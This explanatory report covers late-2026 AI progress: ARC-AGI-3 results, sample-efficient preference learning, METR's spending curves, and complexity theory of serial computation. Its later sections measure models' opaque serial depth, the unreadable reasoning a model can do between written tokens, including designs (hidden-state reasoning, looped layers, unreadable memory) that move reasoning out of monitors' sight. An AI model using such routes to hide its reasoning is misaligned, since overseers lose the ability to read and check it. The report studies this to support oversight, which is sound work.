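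In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that leading models tended either not to figure out how a game worked or, once they did, to play about as efficiently as people. It had expected models to need much more exploration than people even when they succeeded.

The low scores in March may also have exaggerated how slowly models learn. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five public games as closely as possible, using short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the official test, needed 29 steps per level on these versions, compared with 47 for people. Some of the original puzzles depend on spatial reasoning that text can't reproduce, so the two sets of games aren't equally hard. But the result suggests the model could already discover unfamiliar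 rules quickly when it could read the game easily.

### Fast learning or better preparation

A jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores from under 1% to nearly 100% in six months could mean that models became much faster learners, or that their training prepared them much better for the test. The score doesn't account for practice on similar games during training, although Chollet's definition of intelligence would.

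The foundation had already seen signs of this kind of preparation in its older puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour for each number in the puzzles, though the prompt hadn't mentioned the colours or the name of the test. A developer can also generate millions of similar puzzles, have a model solve them, and train it on the successful solutions. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation tried to make such training less useful by giving the private games different mechanics from the public ones.

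Human preparation can also have a large effect on scores. In March, software that researchers at Duke University had designed around a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another game. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December the company Tufa Labs had won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. Competitors can build a system specially for this kind of game, so their scores are weaker evidence of general learning ability.

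Other recent models have scored low on the games of ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize lists Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small at 81.7% on the still puzzles of the previous test, ARC-AGI-2, and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% and 2.82%. Skill with still puzzles evidently doesn't carry over to games by itself. The low scores could mean that the smaller models lack a general ability that the stronger ones have, but they also fit the explanation that developers may have given the stronger models more practice at exploring.

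Another reason GPT-6 Astra got more from each action is that it used a lot of computation on each one. Its best run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Developers make the same trade in training when they use more computation to get by with less data.

Leading models can probably now learn a small, unfamiliar set of rules from as little experience as people need, though it is unknown how much they were prepared for that kind of problem. People also bring prior knowledge to games, as Dubey and colleagues' experiments showed. A more informative test would give models a completely different kind of task without warning and measure how they did on the first attempt. ARC-AGI-3 also tests much less than a job requires. Its games have fixed rules and clear goals, and most people finish or give up within minutes.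 ARC Prize doesn't treat the result as proof of human-level AI.

### Learning from better questions

A model's weights stay fixed throughout ARC-AGI-3. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied a case where the weights change continually. They wanted to reduce the number of human judgements needed to train a model to give answers that people prefer.

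In the usual method, a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and chooses the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the language model then trains to produce answers with high predicted rewards. In the offline version, the original language model writes all the answers, and training starts only after the rater has finished, so the rater may spend a long time comparing the kinds of answers that an improved model would no longer give.

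The new method learns as the choices arrive:

1. The language model writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts.
2. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model each predict which answer in a pair the rater would choose.
3. For each prompt, the program shows the rater the pair for which these predictions differ most.
4. It updates the reward model and the language model, then moves on to the next 64 prompts.

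Step 3 avoids questions that would teach the model little. In one example, the task is to classify a comment about water in food as positive or negative. A choice between "Positive" and "Positive sentiment" would teach it almost nothing. The program favors a choice between "positive" and "neutral", which gives information about the right answer.

Earlier versions of the continuous updating method improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive amount to every training signal.

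The new method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match what offline training achieved with 200,000, a measured tenfold gain in sample efficiency. Asghari and colleagues project that a million choices would match a billion offline, a thousandfold gain, but nobody has run that experiment. They had 200,000 training prompts, so the projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as much data as they used.

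The projection also depends on the slopes of the curves. In the fitted formula, the chance of losing to the original model falls as a power of the number of choices. For the gain to grow from 10 times at 20,000 choices to 1,000 times at a million, the new curve has to be about 2.2 times as steep as the old one. Many improvements in training have shifted a learning curve without making it steeper, so a steeper curve would be unusual. The formula also sets no limit on improvement, although a model with 9 billion parameters may stop improving before it reaches the projected gain.

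The tenfold result relied on a simulated rater, a model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro that had learned from real human choices and also judged the final answers. Real people may be less consistent or harder to predict. The experiment also measured answer quality after a given number of choices, not regret, so it doesn't show how many poor answers users would get along the way. It does show that a learner can need far less data when it can choose its questions, as employees often do when they ask a colleague for help.

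### What METR's spending curves measure

METR has plotted curves for people and AI agents on the same axes, with money on the horizontal axis. Its July 2026 study used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible on eight chips. Since May 2024, contributors had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

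For the human curve, METR interviewed two leading contributors and had a language model estimate how much work went into each record. METR estimated that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, costing roughly $2,500. This rate stayed surprisingly steady as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half.

METR then gave each of six models up to $10,000 to spend over five days, including the cost of experiments. Each model started from the March 2026 record of about 86 seconds. METR summarises the result as an expenditure horizon, the budget above which people get more improvement than the agent for the same money.

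The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the largest improvement, about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%. The agents found most of their improvements early and then slowed down, though the newer ones kept making small gains as spending reached thousands of dollars. People were still making progress at their usual rate.

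The horizons are uncertain because they depend on how much a 1% improvement costs people. Opus 4.8's horizon falls from $3,300 to $120 if that cost is $1,000, and rises to $14,400 if it is $10,000. METR thinks its setup wasted money, since experiments took 70% to 90% of most agents' budgets, but doubts that a cheaper setup would have raised the best result much.

These curves measure the program the agent is working on, not the agent's learning. The two are related, because an agent that learned from its experiments should keep finding improvements for longer. But GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly by adjusting settings, and such a search can produce a better program even if the agent is no better at the work on the last day than on the first. An agent can also learn a lot while its score rises more slowly, because the remaining improvements are harder to find.

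The human curve on METR's graph can likewise stay steady while the people behind it learn quickly. One contributor spent about 70 hours on his first record, mostly learning how the project worked, and about ten minutes on his last, though he said the last wasn't typical. Neither contributor thought that finding improvements had become quicker overall. They had better tools and intuitions, but the good ideas were running out.

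The study would become a test of learning if it gave an agent several similar projects in a row and measured how much the agent spent to reach the same improvement in each. A falling cost would be evidence of learning, as long as the projects were equally hard. Comparing agents that kept their notes with agents that started afresh would show how much the notes helped.

### Predictions about continual learning

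Patel argued in 2025 that the lack of continual learning was a major obstacle to human-level AI, and gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as people do. That summer, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the problem was probably "not as difficult as it seems". In December, his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

Some of the disagreement is about whether a new method is needed. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks reinforcement learning could work much as people learn on the job, by noticing what went well and adjusting. He thinks current models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but that these are differences of degree. In February 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz predicted that context and saved instructions would provide most of the benefit and be good enough, and that this would be clear within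 the year. He added that companies replace their models every few months, so anything trained into one model's weights would soon have to be taught again to its replacement.

A small survey of AI safety researchers in 2026 found very little agreement. Five of the seven who answered gave less than a 50% chance that agents capable of continual learning would be widespread within three years, and three of them gave less than 30%. But four of six thought it more likely than not that the first AI able to do most of the world's paid work would learn continually. One respondent gave 40% for widespread use and 65% for working prototypes that were still too costly, unreliable or insecure to deploy widely. Two objected that the survey's definition of continual learning seemed to require changes to the weights, which would exclude a model that writes new instructions for itself. The survey is better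 evidence of confusion about the question than of what experts expect, because so few people answered.

The same ambiguity makes Douglas's prediction hard to judge as 2026 ends. The improvement in ARC-AGI-3 scores shows that models can learn a good deal within a session when they keep their own reasoning, which supports the view that context would be enough. It doesn't show that they can build up expertise over months, which was Patel's main concern.

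Results from actual jobs are less impressive so far. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that led its index of AI capabilities. The test doesn't separate slow learning from other weaknesses, such as poor judgement, so it can't show whether a lack of continual learning explains the results.

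## Which problems need steps in sequence

Slow learning and limited serial depth are both possible obstacles to human-level AI. How much depth matters depends on the problem, because many calculations that seem to need a long sequence of steps can be done in far fewer by running steps in parallel. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources they need, offers a way to tell which calculations can be shortened this way, though its main claim about serial problems is still unproved.

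### Work and depth

In complexity theory, a circuit is a network of gates, each performing one simple operation and passing on the result. The circuit's work, or size, is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. If every gate has its own processor, calculation time depends on the depth, not on the work.

For example, a circuit can add the numbers 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6 in three rounds:

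1. Four gates add neighbouring pairs and get 4, 5, 14 and 8.
2. Two gates add those results in pairs and get 9 and 22.
3. One gate adds 9 and 22 and gets 31.

The circuit makes seven additions, as does a person adding from left to right, but the person needs seven rounds. For a million numbers, the work is 999,999 additions and the depth is only 20. This works because the grouping of the numbers doesn't affect their sum.

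A circuit's depth means little unless its size is also limited. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a circuit could contain a table with the correct answer for every possible input. With 100 yes-or-no inputs, the table would need about 10^30 entries.

### Parallel problems and P-complete problems

The class TC contains the problems that circuits of polynomial size and polylogarithmic depth can solve. Polynomial size means the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n^3. Polylogarithmic depth means the depth grows no faster than a fixed power of log(n). If n is a million, log2(n) is about 20 and its square is about 400, so such a circuit might replace a million steps with a few hundred rounds.

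These circuits use AND, OR and NOT gates, plus majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. Apart from NOT, each gate can take any number of inputs. TC0 is the part of TC in which the depth stays constant as the input grows. TC also requires that a computer can easily generate the circuit for each input length, since otherwise most of the work could go into designing the circuit.

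P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer, working one step at a time, can solve in polynomial time. It includes everything in TC. Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if it is in TC and inherently serial if it isn't.

The best candidates for inherently serial problems within P are the P-complete ones. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be easily translated into it. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to compute a circuit's output from its diagram and inputs. The obvious method is to work through the gates in order. If someone found a TC method for any P-complete problem, the translations would provide one for every problem in P, so none would be inherently serial.

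Complexity theorists widely believe that TC is smaller than P, but nobody has proved it. AI systems settled several famous questions in complexity theory in 2026, but apparently not this one. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, which separates two classes of polynomials and concerns circuits made only of additions and multiplications. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on his blog Computational Complexity, that the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional classes, which include TC and P. He adds in another post, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), that P versus NP, the best-known question about these classes, is still open and that nobody has a good approach to it.

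Other results from 2026 are a reason not to rely too heavily on expert belief. Many experts believed the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time, and researchers had derived many claims about hard problems from it. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes how OpenAI refuted it in October. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent of matrix multiplication was 2. It turned out to be 9/4, which makes matrix multiplication harder than they thought. A proof that TC equals P would be a much bigger upset than either result, and Liu and colleagues compare its consequences to those of P = NP.

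### Shortcuts through long chains

It is hard to tell by looking whether a chain of steps has a shortcut. Two cellular automata illustrate this. Each has a row of cells containing 0 or 1, and the problem is to predict the value of one cell after many steps.

Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and 0 otherwise. This is the same as adding the two neighbours, with 1 + 1 = 0. After two steps, a cell is the sum of the cell two places to the left, the cell two places to the right, and two copies of its own original value, which cancel out. Two steps are the same as one step applied to cells two places away. The same argument gives jumps of 4, 8, 16 and so on. To predict the row after 1,000 steps, a computer can make six jumps, of 512, 256, 128, 64, 32 and 8 steps, and any number of steps up to a million takes fewer than 20 jumps.

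Rule 110 is about as simple to state as Rule 90. A 0 copies the cell on its right, and a 1 stays 1 unless both its neighbours are 1. But nothing cancels out as it does in Rule 90. Moving patterns in the row can act as the parts of a general-purpose computer, and Neary and Woods proved in 2006 that predicting a cell's later value is P-complete. If TC is smaller than P, Rule 110 has no general shortcut like Rule 90's.

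A chain of links is a more misleading case. Suppose there are 1,000 numbered boxes, each containing a slip with the number of another box, and someone wants to know where the chain from box 1 leads after 512 links. This seems completely serial, because each slip is needed to find the next box. But with a processor for each box, repeated doubling gives the answer in nine rounds:

1. Each processor goes to the box named on its own slip, reads the slip there, and copies that number onto its own. Every slip now points two links ahead.
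2. The processors do the same again, and every slip points four links ahead.
3. After nine rounds, every slip points 512 links ahead, so the slip in box 1 has the answer.

This takes 9,000 lookups instead of 512, so it reduces the depth by increasing the work.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a problem is probably inherently serial if it has an obvious chain in which each step depends on the one before. Following a chain of links fits that description but is in TC, so it is not inherently serial. A better test is whether several steps can be combined into one simple step. Two links in a row can be replaced by a single link, but combining steps of Rule 110 gives a more complicated rule. Two steps depend on five cells, and N steps depend on 2N+1 cells, so a table covering them would need 2^(2N+1) entries.

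### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can solve only problems in TC0 under certain assumptions:

- The number of layers stays the same as the input gets longer.
- The width of the layers grows no faster than a polynomial in the input's length.
- The numbers inside the model have only about log(n) bits.
- The model answers in one forward pass, without writing intermediate steps.

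Under these assumptions, each layer only adds, multiplies and divides short numbers. The largest sums come from attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens. Adding n numbers takes log2(n) rounds when each gate has two inputs, but with majority gates the number of rounds doesn't grow with n. A circuit with majority gates can therefore compute a fixed number of layers in a fixed number of rounds.

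Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that this proof adds the numbers exactly and rounds only at the end, whereas real computers round after every addition. Rounding after each addition can make the sum depend on how the numbers are grouped. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

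Li and colleagues proved that the TC0 limit still holds with this kind of rounding for numbers with a fixed decimal point. Whether it holds for floating-point numbers with about log(n) bits was still an open question. If the number of bits stays constant, as it does in practice, the model can solve only problems in AC0, a smaller class that is like TC0 without majority gates. Such a model can't compute whether the number of 1s in a long enough input is odd or even.

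A problem can be outside TC0 and still be parallel. Suppose someone shuffles five cups n times, and the problem is to find their final order. Two shuffles combine into one, so a circuit can combine them in pairs, as in the addition example, and finish 1,000 shuffles in ten rounds. This problem is in TC but, most theorists believe, not in TC0. If they are right, a transformer with a fixed number of layers will fail on long enough sequences, though a model with 100 layers might handle 1,000 shuffles easily. Liu and colleagues cite a later result by Merrill and Sabharwal that repeating a transformer's layers about log(n) times lets it solve problems like this one.

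Some of the limits don't depend on unproved assumptions. The cup problem is known to be outside AC0, so a transformer with a fixed number of layers and bits of precision can't solve it in general. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) also credits Chen and colleagues (2024) with the first unconditional limits on transformers with several layers.

### Why written steps lift the limit

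A model that writes out intermediate steps can solve any problem in P, given enough of them. Li and colleagues proved this by showing how a transformer could imitate a circuit:

1. They number the gates so that each gate comes after the ones that supply its inputs.
2. The code that marks each position in the text also stores the type of the next gate and the location of its inputs.
3. Attention retrieves those inputs, and the rest of the layer computes the gate's output.
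4. The model writes the output as its next token and moves on to the next gate.

A transformer that writes out T intermediate steps can simulate a circuit of T gates, however deep the circuit is. It can reuse the same few layers for each gate because each result it writes becomes input for later steps.

A handful of steps adds very little to what a transformer can compute. If each step is a 0 or a 1, a model that writes ten steps can produce only 1,024 different texts. A circuit could try all of them in parallel and keep the one the model would have written. More generally, Li and colleagues showed that about log(n) steps don't take a fixed-depth transformer beyond TC0, or beyond AC0 if its numerical precision is a constant number of bits.

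The written steps also have to contain useful results. In an earlier experiment, a model that wrote a row of dots before its answer did no better than one that answered immediately. Li and colleagues say this is because a dot doesn't return an intermediate result to the first layer.

Their proof shows that suitable weights exist, perhaps different ones for each input length, but not that training will find them. To test whether training does, Li and colleagues trained small transformers on four artificial tasks. They trained one group to give only the answer and another to write the intermediate results first. They trained a third group to predict the intermediate results without feeding them back in as input, to check whether the extra training information alone explained any improvement.

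On a version of the cup problem, only models that wrote the steps did well. The others mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing among five options. Writing the steps also improved scores on the circuit value problem and on repeated squaring, with the biggest gains in models with few layers.

The squaring result is weaker evidence about serial problems. In that task, the model repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping the remainder after division by a prime below 1,000. This amounts to following links among fewer than 1,000 numbers, so repeated doubling can shorten it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the task doesn't quite meet the conditions of the usual hardness assumption. The models without written steps may have failed because training didn't find the shortcut or because they had too few layers to use it.

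### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues use this theory to argue that cellular automata, the motion of interacting bodies, sequential decisions and mathematical questions are inherently serial. Under their Serial Scaling Hypothesis, progress on such problems would require more serial computation, for example from chain of thought, repeated layers or recurrent networks, which update their memory after each token.

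Moving objects can behave like a computer. In 1982, Fredkin and Toffoli described how billiard balls bouncing off each other and off walls could carry out any computation. A general method for predicting the balls' positions would therefore have to solve problems as hard as the circuit value problem.

Liu and colleagues extend this to video. A model that keeps track of every object's position and speed can predict the next frame with a small calculation. If it loses track of hidden objects, it has to work through all their collisions since they were last visible. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why generated videos often break the laws of physics. That is speculative, since they don't rule out simpler explanations such as poor training data.

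The theorem for planning concerns a specially designed game. The player sees a circuit with its inputs and a simple chain of gates, and must first commit to either the circuit or the chain. The player then selects gates, and if they all output 1, the reward is the depth of the deepest one. A good first move requires estimating roughly how deep in the circuit a 1 can be found, and even this rough estimate is P-complete. So if TC is smaller than P, every parallel decision rule will sometimes get less than 1%, or any other chosen fraction, of the best possible reward.

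The theorem shows that some planning problems are inherently serial, but the game contains a P-complete problem by design. Liu and colleagues mention several ways around the result. Long serial training might produce a good strategy that is quick to use. An agent can also simulate the consequences of an action before taking it, or its users may accept rare failures.

Their case about mathematics relies on the resemblance between school word problems, whose steps form a network of calculations, and the general problem of evaluating such networks, which is P-complete. But many word problems are much simpler than the general case. Suppose each step multiplies a running total by one number and adds another. Two neighbouring steps can then be combined into one. For example, doubling and adding 5, then tripling and adding 1, is the same as multiplying by 6 and adding 16. Combining all the neighbouring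 pairs at the same time halves the number of steps, so 1,000 steps take about ten rounds. A chain of calculations therefore needn't be inherently serial, though school mathematics may still be easier for a model that writes its steps.

### The theorem on diffusion models

Diffusion models start with random noise and refine it over many steps, one after another. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, those steps don't let the model solve inherently serial problems. If the network that does the refining is in TC0, any problem the model solves reliably is also in TC0, even with infinitely many steps.

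The proof depends on how quickly a well-trained diffusion model converges. Apart from network errors, the gap between the model's output and the ideal output shrinks roughly as d/T, where T is the number of steps and d measures the complexity of the set of possible answers. If d stays the same as questions get longer, a fixed number of steps is accurate enough for questions of any length. A fixed number of passes through a constant-depth network still has constant depth. A majority vote among many copies then removes the randomness.

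Tests of real diffusion models are consistent with this. Image quality stops improving after about 300 steps, and one language model did about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024.

However, the theorem's conditions exclude some important cases. It doesn't apply if the answer becomes more complex as the question gets longer, as it might when a model writes out a long solution. It also assumes a particular training objective, so it doesn't directly cover language models that learn to restore missing tokens. The theorem is much better evidence about a diffusion model that produces one short answer than about one that drafts pages of reasoning.

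### Worst cases and real tasks

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory concerns the general case of each problem, so a parallel method could fail on a few awkward examples and still handle nearly all those that come up in practice. An approximate answer may also be good enough. For example, an engineer might need the pressure of a gas but not the path of each molecule, so the difficulty of predicting every collision wouldn't matter.

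The Sudoku example from Liu and colleagues doesn't fit the theory well either. An ordinary puzzle always has 81 squares, while the theory is about inputs that keep growing. Sudoku on larger grids is NP-complete, so it is probably harder than any problem in P. Liu and colleagues accept that the main obstacle for such problems is likely to be the exponential amount of work, not the length of the chain of steps.

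Results about growing inputs can also be irrelevant at realistic sizes. The algorithm that refuted the exponential-time hypothesis is an extreme case. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to trying every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Similarly, a forecaster could not use a proof that TC is smaller than P to work out whether a model with 100 layers runs out of depth at ten steps or ten thousand.

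Liu and colleagues cite several experiments in which extra depth helped. For a simulated humanoid robot, a control network with 8 layers of 256 units did better than one with 4 layers of 4,096 units, despite having about a hundredth as many weights. On four mathematics benchmarks, one long chain of reasoning consistently beat a majority vote among shorter chains that used the same number of tokens in total.

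These results show that current systems often make better use of serial than parallel computation. They don't show that the tasks are inherently serial, because a deeper network may be easier to train, and a longer chain gives a model more chances to correct its mistakes. Liu and colleagues call for tests that vary the ratio of serial to parallel computation on real tasks, which would measure how much each task depends on steps in sequence.

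## Counting and testing the serial depth of a model

Theorems about growing inputs are little help with a particular model, which has a fixed number of layers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead count a model's operations, and have calculated upper limits on the serial depth of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. Other researchers test what models can do when they don't write any intermediate steps. In September 2026, the two approaches seemed to give conflicting results for a new model from OpenAI.

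### Counting a small network by hand

The count uses circuits like those in complexity theory, except that each wire carries a number instead of a bit. A gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path. A network's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function.

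To measure a model's opaque serial depth, researchers mark the points in its computation that people can read, then find the longest chain of serial steps between one such point and the next. For an ordinary language model, that chain is one forward pass.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit finishes by applying ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

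1. In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU. The four units work at the same time, so the depth is 1 + 1 = 2.
2. In the second hidden layer, each unit multiplies the four results by weights, adds the products in two rounds, and applies ReLU. The depth is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.
3. The output unit multiplies the four new results by weights and adds the products in two rounds. The depth is 1 + 2 = 3.

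The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. With 1,000 units in each hidden layer instead of four, each long sum would take ten rounds instead of two, and the total would be 2 + 12 + 11 = 25. The network would have about 40,000 times as many weights but less than three times the depth.

Nine is an upper limit, because a shallower circuit might give the same results. Finding the shallowest circuit is generally impractical, so the published figures for real models are upper limits too.

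### The figures for Gemma 3

| Model | Layers | Upper limit on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The names give the approximate number of parameters in billions. The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth.

Much of the depth comes from adding up long lists of numbers. The 1B model represents each token by 1,152 numbers, and adding that many takes 11 rounds. Each layer does this several times, along with other sums and many single operations. In 22 of the 26 layers, attention covers only the most recent 512 tokens, and each of these layers has a depth of 169. In the other four, attention can cover the model's full input of 32,768 tokens, so each has a depth of 181. Converting tokens to numbers and back adds 48, so the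 total is 22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490. Doubling the input length would add only 8 to this total.

Checking such a calculation can take a person several hours. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates limits in seconds from a model's code, though the limits it gives for Gemma 3 are nearly 30% higher because it misses some shortcuts. For instance, it may count adding a constant to a long sum as a separate step, when the constant could be one more item in the sum.

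Brown-Cohen and colleagues also ran the program on a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token (11 billion of its 91 billion parameters). The program gave a depth of 4,096 for this model, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They take this as a sign that the mixture-of-experts design reduces depth, but their model also had fewer layers, 28 compared with Gemma's 48. At Gemma's depth per layer, 28 layers would have a depth of about 6,600, so the smaller number of layers explains more than half of the difference.

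### How depth grows in other designs

A model's design can matter far more than its size. The table compares the longest unreadable chains in four imaginary models, each with 100 layers and 1,000 tokens or steps of reasoning.

| Design | Longest unreadable chain |
|---|---|
| Transformer that writes its reasoning | 100 layers |
| Recurrent network | about 1,100 steps |
| Transformer that reasons in hidden states | 100,000 layers |
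| Model with a lasting, unreadable memory | no fixed limit |

In a 100-layer transformer, later tokens can use hidden results from earlier ones, but a path of computation can still pass through at most 100 layers before it reaches a written token.

A recurrent network also passes a memory from one token to the next within a layer, so a path through it can go up 100 times and sideways about 1,000 times. This is an upper limit, and some recurrent designs have shortcuts. Sheffield and colleagues point out that Mamba, a well-known recurrent design, updates its memory by a rule whose steps can be combined, like the jumps in Rule 90. Mamba's depth is therefore only moderately higher than a transformer's.

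Reasoning in hidden states means sending the numbers from the top layer straight back to the bottom one, without turning them into a token. In a 100-layer model, each step adds another 100 layers to the chain. COCONUT, a method published by Meta in 2024, works this way.

A lasting memory that people can't read removes the limit. The model can retrieve an item, process it further and store the result, so a stored item may depend on a chain of hidden calculations that began months earlier.

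If someone found a reliable way to translate hidden states into words, the figure for reasoning in hidden states would drop from 100,000 layers to 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't define "readable" exactly, but they suggest some tests, such as whether a reader can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the supposedly readable material alone.

### Redwood's stricter rule

Sheffield and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to supply a definition, an early version of which appeared in September 2026. Under their rule, an output is a readable break in the chain if it meets three conditions:

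1. The model first learned to produce such outputs by imitating material that people understand, which can include code and images as well as prose.
2. Nearly every possible output is a token whose meaning comes from that early training. This excludes hidden states, blends of several tokens and newly invented tokens.
3. The developer hasn't changed the model so that it treats the tokens as some other kind of data, such as a code for its hidden states.

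A company can apply this rule before it trains a model, because the result depends only on the design, the training plan and how the model will run. But a chain of thought still counts as readable even if ordinary reinforcement learning turns it into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues accept this drawback because they mainly want to detect design changes.

They also now let a gate compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, in circuits of up to 10^26 gates. One gate can therefore multiply two numbers by fixed weights, add the products and apply ReLU. This and a few similar savings lower the limit for Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 to 1,954, though the model is the same.

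Depths are therefore comparable only when people count them the same way. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, an essay from September 2026, mentions another estimate, by the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger, that a forward pass of GPT-3 takes about 400 serial operations. That is about four for each of its 96 layers, compared with 75 per layer for Gemma 3 1B under Redwood's rules and 173 under Brown-Cohen's.

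For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula:

Depth ≈ L × (4 × log2(d) + log2(S) + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers represent each token, and S is the length of the text in tokens. The formula rounds both logarithms up. A model with 100 layers, 16,384 numbers per token and a text of about a million tokens has a depth of 100 × (56 + 20 + 17) = 9,300. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth to 18,600, while doubling d raises it only to 9,700 and doubling the length of the text raises it only to 9,400.

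This explains why they found that depth closely follows the number of layers in most open models. They also found that depth has grown slowly in recent years. By their count, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that.

Depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of active parameters, so a model with 16 times as many is about twice as deep. They use this to project future growth:

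1. The training compute of leading models has grown about fivefold a year.
2. Under the Chinchilla law, the best number of active parameters grows as the square root of training compute.
3. Depth then grows as the eighth root of compute, which is about 1.22 times a year.
4. At that rate, it doubles every three to four years.

The projection assumes that developers keep building standard transformers and follow the Chinchilla law, which many don't.

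Two recent Chinese models have more serial depth than one would expect from their layer counts. Kimi-K3 uses a form of recurrent memory in some of its layers, and Sheffield and colleagues think its extra depth may be a real increase in hidden reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's extra depth comes from a routine that repeatedly rescales a small table of numbers. The routine runs twice in each of the model's 61 layers and adds about 100 steps each time, or about 12,200 in all, but it handles only 16 numbers at a time and has no learned weights. Sheffield and colleagues consider counting these steps a flaw in their measure, because such steps can't contribute much to reasoning.

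### Running the same layers again

A developer can also add depth without adding layers, by running some of the existing ones several times before the model produces a token. This is called recurrent depth, and a model that uses it is a looped transformer. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built one with 3.5 billion parameters:

1. Two layers convert the input into hidden states.
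2. A block of four layers combines this converted input with a second set of hidden states, which starts as random numbers.
3. The block's output goes back into the same block, again together with the converted input. This repeats as many times as the user chooses.
4. Two final layers turn the result into a prediction of the next token.

The model has only eight distinct layers, but a forward pass with 32 loops goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. During training, the number of loops varied randomly, averaging about 32, so that the model would learn to work with different amounts of computation.

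| Test | 1 loop | 32 loops |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, with written steps | 0% | 35% |
| Choosing a sensible ending to a passage | 29% | 65% |
| Harder science questions | 24% | 38% |
| Recall of science facts | 47% | 94% |

The scores with one loop exaggerate the benefit of looping, because the model had mostly trained with many more loops. A fairer comparison is with a second model of the same design that trained with a single pass through the block. After 180 billion tokens of training, the single-pass model scored 1.8% in mathematics and the looped model scored 9.0%. But the looped model also did much more calculation on each token, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from doing the steps in sequence.

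The benefit of extra loops depended on the task. Scores for choosing an ending stopped improving after about eight loops, while those for mathematics continued to rise. In an earlier, failed training run, the model learned to ignore the results of previous loops. It predicted text equally well with one loop or 32, so it got no benefit from most of its 132 available layers of depth.

Looping multiplies depth only by the number of loops, provided that nothing else carries hidden results from later loops back to earlier ones. One way to save memory breaks this condition. A transformer normally stores intermediate results for each token so that later tokens can use them. Geiping and colleagues found that their model could store the results of only the last 16 loops, with the 17th overwriting the first, and still perform well. Then the first loop on the next token uses what the 17th loop on the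 previous token produced. Information moves from a late loop to an early one without passing through a readable token, and this can happen at every token. Sheffield and colleagues note that depth then grows in proportion to the length of the text.

### The reports about GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its forthcoming model, Astra. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...*, reports that some safety researchers feared OpenAI was giving up the ability to check a model by reading its reasoning, and that several worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the method further.

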